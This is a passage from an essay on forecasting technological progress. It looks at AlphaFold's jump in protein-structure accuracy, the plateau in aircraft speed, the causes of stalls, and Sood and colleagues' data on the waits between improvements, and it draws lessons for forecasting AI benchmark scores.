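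In protein structure prediction, the practical threshold was accuracy close to that of experiments, which many researchers put at a score of about 90 out of 100 in the CASP contest. The best scores on the hardest proteins stayed at around 40 or below for the decade before 2018. That year DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median of about 59 on them, and two years later AlphaFold2 reached about 87. AlphaFold2's better-known score of 92 covers all proteins in the contest, so it isn't comparable with the 59.

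Both of those scores are for "free modelling", the category for proteins that do not detectably resemble any known structure. The proteins change from one contest to the next, so the 2020 set could have been easier, but other groups' results suggest that this explains little of the gain. *Protein Structure Prediction* reports results in TM-scores, a different measure that runs from 0 to 1. AlphaFold2 averaged 0.84 on the 23 free-modelling proteins of 2020, while the next best group listed averaged 0.61. On the easiest proteins, AlphaFold2's lead was smaller, at 0.95 against 0.85.

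In the first AlphaFold, a neural network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate program then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold2's redesigned network produced the three-dimensional structure directly and refined it repeatedly. Its developers could therefore train the whole system on errors in the final shape, rather than training a network only to predict distances.

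There were some early signs of the 2018 jump. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) write in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* that deep learning for predicting which amino acids lie close together first appeared at the 2012 contest, and that such predictions had been the key direction for progress since 2014. Their own system used them to finish third of 98 in 2018. A forecaster who followed the accuracy of these intermediate predictions would have had more reason for optimism than one who followed only the final scores, but still little basis for predicting AlphaFold2's redesign.

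This is the clearest case of a score near 60 quickly reaching a level good enough for practical use. Still, the rise from 59 to 87 was only 1.54 units of log-odds in 24 months, or 0.064 a month. That is less than half the pace of AISI's self-replication scores. This slower rise was enough for practical use because the threshold was about 90 rather than 99.

Extending that pace would have given a score of 99 by mid-2024. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports average scores of 82.5 for AlphaFold2 and 83.8 for its successor, AlphaFold3, on 12 single-chain proteins from that year's contest. The proteins were different from those used earlier, so these averages don't show that accuracy fell, but they give no sign of a steady climb to 99. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because many proteins move and experiments have errors.

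Some of the shortfall comes from choosing the wrong prediction. Taking the best of AlphaFold3's five top-ranked structures for each protein raised the average from 83.8 to 87.0, but a user who does not know the true structure cannot reliably tell which of the five is best.

The organisers first used the contests to test whether prediction methods were useful at all, and now mostly use them to assess how close the methods are to making experiments unnecessary, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

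### Aircraft speed

The speed record for aircraft rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Astral Codex Ten attributes the plateau to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything faster. Higher speeds were physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, but another aircraft had to carry it into the air, and it was useless for ordinary transport.

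Passenger aircraft speeds levelled off well below the air speed record. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Airlines also found more demand for low fares than for faster flights.

### What each cause looks like in advance

| Case | Main cause of the stall | Outcome |
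|---|---|---|
| Polio | The remaining cases were harder to prevent | Still not eradicated in 2026 |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and governments stopped ordering enough reactors | Share of electricity roughly halved |
| Speech recognition | The old method had little left to give | A new method brought errors near the human level |
| Protein structure | The old methods could not handle unfamiliar proteins | A new method came close to experimental accuracy |
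| Aircraft speed | Few customers would pay for more | Record unbroken since 1976 |

The pattern of failures can show whether the remaining cases are harder than those already solved. If failures are concentrated in a few places or a few kinds of task, the average rate of past improvement is a poor guide to future progress on them, as with a benchmark on which a fifth of the tasks are far harder than the rest. More effort may still help, but it has to be aimed at the harder cases.

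When a method nears its limit, competing groups tend to stall at similar scores despite continued work and funding. Human performance or experiments may still show that much better results are possible. A forecast then needs to cover both the chance that someone finds a better method and the speed of progress afterwards. The old scores provide little information about either. Speech recognition and protein structure prediction both improved quickly once a new method arrived, but researchers had worked on each problem for decades before that.

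A loss of investment usually shows up in budgets and orders before it affects performance. It can also stop a technology that could still improve a lot, as happened with nuclear power and fast aircraft. For AI, the warning sign would be a fall in spending on research or new data centres while benchmark scores were still rising.

The causes can combine. When a method yields smaller gains for the same money, investors have a reason to leave, and without their funding, researchers are less likely to find a replacement method.

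### How often do technologies stall?

This section includes only technologies that stalled, so it cannot show how common stalls are. Estimating their frequency requires a sample of technologies chosen without regard to whether they stalled.

The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis assembled such a set for a 2005 study and later extended it. They describe improvement as coming in spurts, with many periods of no progress in between. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then improved enough to retake the lead.

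The larger study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), covers 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and car batteries. For each technology, the researchers recorded the best performance (for lamps, light per watt) of any product on sale each year. They then estimated the typical time between improvements.

The waits ranged from a little over a year for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. The median wait was about four and a half years, and 12 of the 25 waits lasted five years or more. If improvements arrived at random with an average wait of four and a half years, a technology would have a 64 percent chance of no improvement in the next two years and a 33 percent chance of none in the next five. A few years without improvement is therefore normal and is weak evidence of a permanent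 ceiling.

Sood and colleagues also tested several forecasting methods on the last five years of data for each technology, which they had held back. The table gives the median errors for methods that used only past performance. They measured performance on a logarithmic scale, so the last column gives each error as a percentage.

| Forecasting method | Median error | A forecast that was too high would be off by |
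|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 57% |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 | 36% |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 31% |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 27% |
| Steps and waits | 0.20 | 22% |

Predicting no change was more accurate than the exponential curve and both S-curves. The researchers' own method, which predicts the size of the next improvement and the wait before it, did best. When they added information such as the number of competing technologies, its error fell to 0.13, while the exponential and logistic curves still did worse than predicting no change. However, the differences among the simpler methods are small, and the results come from only 25 technologies.

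Waits between improvements are probably shorter in AI. Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies improve in larger steps with less time between them, and record scores on major AI benchmarks have often risen several times in a year. Even the lull on Humanity's Last Exam lasted only about seven months.

The study also leaves out technologies that never reached the market, so it probably understates how often development fails. Its measures, such as light per watt or dots per inch, have no ceiling at 100 percent. It cannot be used to estimate the chance that a system with a 60 percent success rate will reach 99. To estimate that, researchers would need to follow many systems from the time they first passed 60 percent, including those since forgotten.
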